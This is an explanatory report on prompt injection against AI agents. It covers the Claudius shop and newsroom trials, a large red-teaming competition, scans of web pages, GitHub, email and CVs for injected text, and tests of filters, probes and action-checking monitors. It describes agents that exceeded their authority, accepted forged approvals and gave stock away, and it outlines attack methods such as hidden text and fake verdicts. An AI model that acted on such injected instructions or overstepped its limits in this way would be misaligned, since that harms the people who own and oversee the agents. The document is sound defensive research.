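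The agent also had an easier job than the ones in *Agents of Chaos*. It had one clearly named secret to protect, and it was instructed to distrust the only channel that strangers could use. Almost all its mail was hostile, so being too suspicious did little harm. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails as probable injections, which would make a finance manager's agent miss real invoices. At around the 500th attack, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise.

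### A shop that customers could talk into bad deals

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that works on AI-run businesses, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff messaged it over Slack. Anthropic gave it tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, look up suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research a requested product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Most weeks no longer ended in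 a loss, and Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of this manager. The two agents used the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work.

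The better results cannot be credited to any single change, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and roles over overlapping periods, and its employees had also begun to tire of haggling.

Claudius remained easy to mislead about authority. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had backed a particular choice. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the manager with appointing one and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse this. Claudius also exceeded its authority without being tricked. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer, although it had no power to hire anyone. The $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

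### Forged board papers in a newsroom

Anthropic then opened the trial to outsiders, installing Claudius at a newspaper for three weeks in mid-November 2025, as Joanna Stern describes in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The first version, again on Sonnet 3.7, initially refused to buy a PlayStation or sell cigarettes. It became easier to manipulate after the newspaper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it announced a two-hour period in which everything would be free. Another told Claudius that it had broken a plainly fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought the PlayStation and gave it away, by which time it was more than $1,000 in debt. The newspaper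 later returned the console.

Purchases in this version needed approval from Stern, who was running the experiment and had good reason to let it continue. A trial would test human approval better if the approver were trying to protect the money.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash as manager. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. The journalist who had sent the 140 messages then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting. According to these papers, the board had suspended the manager's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the papers appeared to be fabricated and looked like fraud. Seymour Cash told Claudius to accept nothing without confirmation from one of four named people. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was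 free again. Stern mentions no confirmation from any of the four.

The extra oversight therefore produced a correct suspicion and a sensible check, but neither determined the outcome. Nothing outside the two models stopped them from changing the prices before the check was complete. The second version had an $80 spending limit per order, but that does not protect a shop whose models can cut its prices to zero.

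Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing history of messages may have crowded out the agent's goals and rules. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its customers use. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs later told Fortune (2026) that the agent does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred requests in parallel. That fits the explanation about message history, but nobody has published a test that separates the effect of a crowded context from the effect of 70 journalists making persistent and inventive attempts.

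### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

Competitions record failed attacks as well as successful ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest 2026 study of this kind considered here, analyses a contest with $40,000 in prizes run by the security company Gray Swan AI. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through a user's task and let the participant insert text at one place in an email, file or web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

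The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These success rates are considerably lower than they would be if only the harmful action counted, because the attack also had to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its reply met the other conditions in only about half of those.

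Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks developed on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that uses a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against stronger ones, even if nobody has targeted its own model.

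The sample of 44 is small, and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Some attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them against the model on which they had first succeeded. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reaches the same conclusion about transfer, but it is not an independent check because CAISI helped with the study's analysis.

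More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Attackers' success rates correlated only weakly with the models' scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's family seemed to matter more. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which at least prevented them from choosing targets by reputation.

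The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a benchmark in which single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. The reported 20.0 per cent is lower, which suggests that some situations were much easier to attack than others, and so that persistence helps an attacker most where the agent already has a weakness.

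### What success counts can tell an organisation

All these trials invited people to attack, so they cannot show how often anyone attacks an agent in ordinary use. The successful attacks show what is possible, and the competition's percentages describe the efforts of its participants, which varied widely. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of the families every attack came from a single person. One skilled attacker may therefore be much more dangerous than the average attempt suggests.

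The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, and the organisers asked providers to switch off additional filters. But participants had only one message to influence the agent, whereas the journalist in the newsroom trial had more than 140. A patient attacker could therefore succeed more often than the percentages suggest.

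An earlier Gray Swan competition, in March and April 2025, drew nearly 2,000 participants. The Decoder reports that more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. The similarity to the 2026 figure is weak evidence of whether agents have improved, because the models, scenarios and definitions of success were different.

### Claimed identity and permission

In the live trials, as in the scripted experiments, agents often acted without establishing whether the person asking had permission. Boots's agents requested unauthorised releases even when they had the facts right. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents carried out requests from people they had no reason to mistake for their owners. Better identity checks would have exposed the person impersonating the owner in the private channel, but would not have stopped the researcher who obtained 124 email records without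 pretending to be the owner.

Verification was also weak in both settings. The agents that checked a supposedly stolen account by asking the account itself made much the same mistake as the SEA agents that trusted an attacker's accomplices. In the newsroom, the agents asked for independent confirmation and then went ahead anyway.

The evidence on claims of authority is less clear. Boots's test of a claimed official role was inconclusive, and the live trials include striking successes for false authority but no matched control. The closest comparison is Ash's encounter with someone posing as its owner, because Ash refused the same person when he used his own name. Ash also refused him under the owner's name until he opened a new channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation. The missing record may have mattered as much as the false name.

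## How often it happens and what rarity does to alarms

To find out how often people try to manipulate agents without being invited to, researchers have searched web pages, software projects, emails and job applications for text written for an AI reader.

### Instructions in web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

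The researchers added about 3,300 injections from two databases of internet-connected servers and sorted the whole collection by purpose, allowing each injection more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
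| Override its instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive may be self-defence. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators themselves placed about 81 per cent of the injections, and the main targets appear to be programs that collect web content for AI companies. But 157 of the disruptive injections contain destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database.

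Google published the results of a similar scan in 2026, which used pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human review. The scan found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, marketing and attempts to keep agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by website authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

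Both scans began by searching for known phrases, so they would probably miss a plausible business story that contains none of those phrases. OpenAI considers that kind of attack the most effective. The scans' results are therefore better evidence about blunt commands than about social engineering.

### Hidden text on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software, is a more attractive target. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and some of those agents have access to passwords. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub does not display to people but passes to an agent with the rest of the page. Two language models selected text that seemed to address an AI, and software removed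 anything copied from a project's own templates. Reviewers then checked the remaining 5,251 items individually.

Hidden text for agents was confirmed in 2,281 items, about 16 per million examined. In two-thirds of these, projects were using the text to coordinate their own agents. Most of the others set the style of an AI's writing or restricted what agents could do. Only 43 were attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items examined.

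Even that small number may include tests. Nakibly and Babo excluded eleven declared security tests, along with attacks that owners had aimed at their own projects. But six of the remaining attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Another eleven came from one account and tried to get visiting agents to follow that account and endorse its projects. Without those two groups, 26 attacks remain.

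The average rate is also a poor guide to any one project's risk. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six prominent technology companies, and four of those targeted a single Google project.

Some of the attacks were clearly social engineering. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, including one that falsely told a Microsoft project's agent that a report had already passed review. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, obeyed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. The sample is small, with only one try per attack on each model, but it shows that some of the attacks could work on a current model.

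### Emails and job applications

Mail providers can see attempts that a public scan cannot reach. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company's Defender software caught almost 10,000 prompt-injection attempts in email over four weeks. Calculating a rate would require the number of emails scanned. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) draws on more than 3.1 billion emails from January alone. If Microsoft had scanned only that many, the rate would be about three attempts per million emails.

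Vendors may also mean different things by "attempt". Bertiger and Wescott, of the email-security company Sublime, write that the most common type of attempt they see is meant to get a malicious email past an AI filter. The sender hides text from a real shop's newsletter or a romance novel in the message to make it look harmless. They put the better-known type, which orders an AI to do something forbidden, at less than 1 per cent, but do not say of what total. Many analysts would not call the hidden newsletter text prompt injection, because it gives no orders. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda found other emails meant to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

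Some of the text is marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The links typically sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, but they also contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is deceptive because a user who clicks for a summary has not agreed to that change, though the companies wanted recommendations rather than passwords. The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not how many people received one or how many assistants followed the instructions.

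The rate is much higher in job applications. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Their software looked for text hidden from human readers, and a language model then judged whether the applicant meant to manipulate the screening. This process flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 per cent. The researchers call this a lower bound, although their manual checks suggest about 14 per cent of the flags were wrong.

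More than 90 per cent of the CV injections were hidden skills, experience or keywords rather than instructions. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to influence keyword-matching software. If only hidden instructions counted as prompt injection, the rate would be below about 0.1 per cent.

### What incident counts leave out

Incident databases include only events that someone noticed and reported. According to Robylon, an AI vendor, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranked the risks of AI systems in 2026 by combining practitioners' votes with about 6,639 documented incidents. Robylon says prompt injection "barely registers" among those incidents. OWASP attributes this to experienced teams now stopping most attacks. The count may also be low because there are few serious attempts, or because victims seldom notice or disclose them. Robylon's account is second-hand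 and gives no figure for prompt injection, so it cannot show which explanation is right and deserves little weight.

Annual security reports usually sort incidents by how the attacker got in or what the attacker took. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026* warns that attackers already target AI systems, but the key figures on its summary page cover such things as data theft, voice phishing and business email impersonation, and none is a count of deceived agents. *Are Your AI Assistants Under Attack?* (Robb, 2025) cites an IBM finding that phishing accounts for 16 per cent of breaches. That category could include an email that deceived the finance manager's agent, along with the emails that deceived people. Microsoft Defender already groups the two together by treating an email that contains a prompt injection as high-confidence phishing (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for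 Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026).

Insiders who use agents are even harder to find in these totals. If the departing salesperson has an agent collect the client files, an analyst will probably record data theft by an employee. If a thief does the same from the salesperson's account, the analyst will probably record stolen credentials. The agent appears in the statistics only if someone also records which tool the person used. Scans of web pages and email don't capture these cases, because an employee's request to an agent appears in neither.

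### Concern, suspicion and confirmation

Surveys of security staff produce far larger numbers. Darktrace's *5 Ways AI is changing traditional security models according to modern CISOs* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the security professionals in the company's survey were concerned about the security implications of AI agents across their workforce. Darktrace sells a product for securing agents, and the article gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. The figure would include people worried about careless staff as well as those worried about fraudsters, and it does not measure how worried they were.

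*AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of US IT leaders by BeyondID, an identity-security company. Thirty-seven per cent named AI impersonation of users as their top concern, while 6 per cent said that securing non-human identities, which include agents' accounts, was their most difficult challenge. These figures answer different questions, and a manager may reasonably think that agents' accounts are risky and that something else is harder to secure. The gap between the figures therefore need not reflect a failure of governance, which is how BeyondID presents it. Jackson's article omits the sample size and question wording. Among respondents in healthcare, 61 per cent said their business had suffered an identity-related attack, but such an attack need not involve an agent.

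None of these percentages measures how often agents are deceived. The figures for concern give the share of survey respondents who said they were worried. Someone still has to investigate a suspected incident, and it is confirmed only when evidence shows that the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the office example, a hidden instruction in the manager's mailbox is only an attempt. If the agent reads it and then opens the payroll, the company has reason to suspect an incident. The incident is confirmed if the company finds in its logs that the agent sent the payroll to a stranger because of that email.

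Darktrace similarly distinguishes scanning from exploitation in a November 2026 post about flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites. It saw hundreds of internet addresses scanning its customers' systems in activity linked to the flaws, but no direct evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Counting the scans as incidents would have made the activity look like a large wave of attacks.

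### Why most alarms can be false

Rarity also makes attacks harder to detect, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. In an invented example, an organisation's agents run 100,000 sessions and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of one in 10,000. Its detector has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On average, it flags 9.5 of the hostile sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

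The table shows what happens if the organisation improves the detector. All the figures are invented.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Hostile sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 48.7% |

Catching every hostile session makes almost no difference to the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate has to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson concluded that the false positive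 rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

The GitHub study had the same problem with real data. After the template check, 1,019 items had the models' attack label, and human reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. The 987 mistakes were about seven per million items scanned, far fewer than the hypothetical detector would make, but they made up 97 per cent of the attack labels. The models had also put the other 11 real attacks in a less serious category.

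An organisation cannot simply replace the invented base rate with one from the scans, because those rates are per web page, GitHub item or CV, and one agent session may involve hundreds of outside documents or none. A well-known software project will also attract more attacks than an obscure one.

### Making rare alarms useful

A detector can still help if it scores sessions, as many do, because investigators can start with the most suspicious ones. If nine of the ten hostile sessions were among the 100 highest-scoring, the team could find those nine by checking 100 sessions instead of about 1,000 alarms. This works only if hostile sessions score higher than honest but unusual ones, which is less likely when a good pretext makes a request look ordinary.

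Another option is to investigate only the sessions that two detectors both flag. If both were like the original detector and their errors were independent, they would both flag about nine hostile sessions and ten harmless ones. Nearly half the alarms would then be real, but the organisation would miss, on average, about half a hostile session more than with one detector. In practice the errors may overlap, because one odd request from an honest employee can set off both detectors.

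Detectors that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used one detector that measured the size and colour of text in a CV and another that compared the extracted text with an image of the page. They checked 100 CVs that both detectors had flagged, and all were real cases. The share was 60 per cent for CVs that only the first detector flagged and 48 per cent for those that only the second flagged.

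An alarm can also be more credible when other organisations have similar ones. Darktrace is developing a method that groups similar alarms across its customers. In one test, the method linked activity at dozens of customers to what was probably a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. It might also expose an attacker who tries the same pretext on many companies, but it would do little to catch an employee misusing an agent at one company.

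The organisation could also reserve alarms for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions involve sending money or files outside, and all ten hostile sessions are among them. The original detector would then produce about 30 alarms, nearly a third of them real. This approach would miss an attacker who only wanted the agent to read something, and the organisation would have to decide in advance which actions are serious.

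A false alarm also takes less work to resolve if the response is a quick question to the finance manager instead of an investigation. Even 1,000 unnecessary questions might be tolerable when spread across a large workforce. But the question doesn't help if it goes to an account that a thief controls.

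## Tests of detectors for manipulated agents

Detectors for manipulated agents work at five points between the arrival of a message and the action it leads to. A filter can classify the incoming text, and a probe can read the activity inside the model as it processes that text. A second model can compare the agent's proposed action with what the user asked for. Other software can track untrusted content to the point where it would influence a risky action, such as sending a file. A person can also confirm the action through a separate channel.

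Suppose the finance manager asks her agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message, apparently from the auditors, falsely says that she has approved the transfer of a supplier list and gives an address to send it to. The message is polite, has no hidden text, and closely resembles one the real auditors might have written.

Researchers have published many measurements of filters, probes and second models, but few of content tracking and hardly any of confirmation through a separate channel. Detectors measure worse when attackers adapt to them, so published detection rates are best read as upper limits.

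### Filters on incoming text

An input filter is usually a small language model trained to tell injections from harmless text. It gives each email, web page or database record a score between 0 and 1 before the agent processes it. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software drops the text or stops the task. A filter needs no change to the agent or its model, so it is the easiest of these checks to add.

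In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) independently tested fifteen downloadable filters. Liu used two public sets of simulated agent tasks: AgentDojo, which covers banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results, which had to be harmless because they contained no planted attacks. Liu then planted published attacks, reran the calls and counted any result that had changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

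The table gives some of the results as percentages. The figures for harmless material use each filter's default threshold. The detection rates use a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless material.

| Filter | Harmless results flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
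| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it would have stopped more than half of the benign AgentDojo tasks. It gave its highest possible score to a result containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

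Liu traced PIGuard's success on BIPIA to its training data, which contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Training on the wording alone did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the attacks in its training data and 55.8 per cent of the others. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both sets of agent tasks, had trained on structured tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the training data that could be checked. A company choosing a filter would therefore learn more from testing it on its own agent's mail and records than from a published score.

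False alarms were more predictable than detection. Filters that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do the same on τ-bench, though results on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on these benchmarks. Small changes in presentation also affected the false-alarm rate. One filter, Sheltron, accepts a label stating where a text came from. It flagged 85.6 per cent of harmless τ-bench results with a generic label and 4.4 per cent with the correct one.

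Real mail is messier than these simulated records. Liu could not test commercial filters that run only on a vendor's servers, and chose each 1 per cent threshold using the same harmless material that was in the test, which favours the filters.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a filter. Liu gave two such models the user's request along with each tool result. At the same false positive rate, they caught between 54 and 78 per cent of attacks on the agent tasks, fewer than the best small filters. Detection also depends heavily on the wording of the question put to the model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four versions of the question with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, and its detection rate for injections in outside material ranged from 11 to 93 per cent. The version that caught 93 per cent also flagged 91.1 per cent of the harmless emails in one dataset.

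### Why a plausible story gets past a filter

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI argues that input filters do not usually catch the most advanced attacks, which resemble social engineering, because spotting them is like spotting a lie without knowing the context. Its example is the office email that worked 50 per cent of the time in tests on ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not report testing a filter on that email or any other attack.

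Liu's results give OpenAI's argument some support. Prismor caught most of the AgentDojo attacks, which are explicit orders addressed to the model, but few of those planted in τ-bench's product names. On BIPIA, nearly every filter missed most of the injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. But all of these attacks were planted instructions, so a fair test of the argument would instead use false business stories matched with true ones.

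The message about the supplier list shows why such a test would be hard to pass. A filter could detect that an outsider is asking for a file, but not that the approval is false, because it has no record of what the manager has approved. If it flagged every message that mentioned an approval, it would delay much of a finance department's mail.

Filters are still worth having. They need little computing power, since Liu's had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while the general-purpose models had 7 or 8 billion. They catch crude attempts, which people continue to leave on web pages and in software projects. A filter that logs its scores also records who sent suspicious text and when, even if the agent ignored it. An investigator who finds a blunt command from one sender has a reason to reread that sender's more plausible messages. OpenAI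 concludes that a defence "cannot rely only on filtering inputs", so filters can still serve alongside other checks.

### Probes inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples with and without injections. The model already computes the hidden state, so the probe adds very little computation. Only the company that provides the model, or a customer that runs an open model itself, can use a probe, because it requires access to the hidden states.

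The usual tests, in which probes score almost perfectly, are too easy, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs on each of six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. For tasks in applications used in training, a formula with no data from inside the model reached 0.96 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as the length of the latest tool result and the number of messages so far. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a probe could score well by learning timing and length.

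Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless case from the same moment in the same task. The first was the same conversation without the injection, the second had a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third had an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also trained a new probe whose training data included examples of the first two kinds. The table gives the median percentage flagged across the six models. All rows use the default threshold except the last, which uses a stricter one that flags 1 per cent of normal tool results in the training applications.

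| Case | Usual probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no injection | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack as plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |
| Attacks that the agent obeyed | 79 | 95 | 80 | 82 |

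Better training examples removed most of the false alarms. They contributed less to the rise from 79 to 95 per cent in the last row, because a different method of fitting the probe had already raised that figure to 91 per cent with the old examples. In applications absent from its training data, the new probe also missed many more attacks written as plain text.

Kale and Vishwanath use a probe only to decide which tool results get a slower second check. They estimated how much checking a million tool results would require if 1 per cent were hostile. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe would send 315,000 results for checking and the new one 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours for the usual probe and 21 for the new one. At least 64,000 of the new probe's alarms would be false, because only 10,000 results would be hostile.

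A probe may also respond to an attack that did no harm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internal activity on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. On Qwen3.6, PIShield, which learns to recognise that an injection is present, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, had an AUROC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones.

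A company that wants to know who is attacking it would prefer the first kind of signal, and one that wants to stop an agent before it does harm would prefer the second. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, did not set a threshold, so they report no detection or false positive rates. They also adapted the methods to a common format, so the original versions might perform differently.

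Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of data. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained probes on 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in this one. On one set of attacks on agents, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

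In the supplier list example, a probe might detect that text in an email is asking the agent to do something. But the email has none of the formatting that makes many test attacks stand out, and the new probe had more trouble with attacks like that in unfamiliar applications. A message from the real auditors would ask for the same thing and might produce much the same activity in the model. Nothing inside the model could show whether the manager had approved the transfer unless the model had received that information some other way.

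### Comparing each action with the request

An action-to-task check examines what the agent is about to do rather than what it has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the current project without approval, and a second model decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services.

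The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the second model towards a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker would plant instructions there. The second model first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning. A blocked agent receives the reason and tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

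On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone had a false positive rate of 8.5 per cent. Adding the second look cut that rate to 0.4 per cent, but on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, it raised the share missed from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent.

The full check also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Claude was overeager to help in these cases, so they are only a rough guide to how the check handles deception.

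In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It had found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as permission for a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the second model's instructions but found no version that was better overall.

In the office example, the second model would not receive the message from the supposed auditors, so the false approval could not mislead it directly. It would see a request to summarise the mail, followed by an attempt to send a file to an outside address, which it would probably block. The outcome is less certain if the manager had told the agent to help the auditors with whatever they needed, or had approved a similar transfer the week before, because the second model would then see real evidence of her approval, though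 not for this transfer.

Outside groups have also tested auto mode, though at Anthropic's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved auto mode's check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve the check, but it also did better on a set that Apollo had kept back.

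Trajectory Labs, another testing company, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times on each of several models. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, a permission mode in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

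A command can match the user's request exactly and still have effects the user didn't ask for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which also overwrote the project's source code. The paper's alternative is to give the approving model a short report of the command's effects. With the report, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. Such a report would help less with the supplier list, because the effect of sending a file is already obvious and the uncertainty is about whether the agent has permission to send it.

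### Following untrusted content to a risky action

OpenAI applies source-sink analysis, an older technique from software security, to agents. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. An attacker needs both, so designers look for places where content from a source can affect a sink, and put a safeguard at the sink. The safeguard can work even if nobody recognises the attacker's story as a lie.

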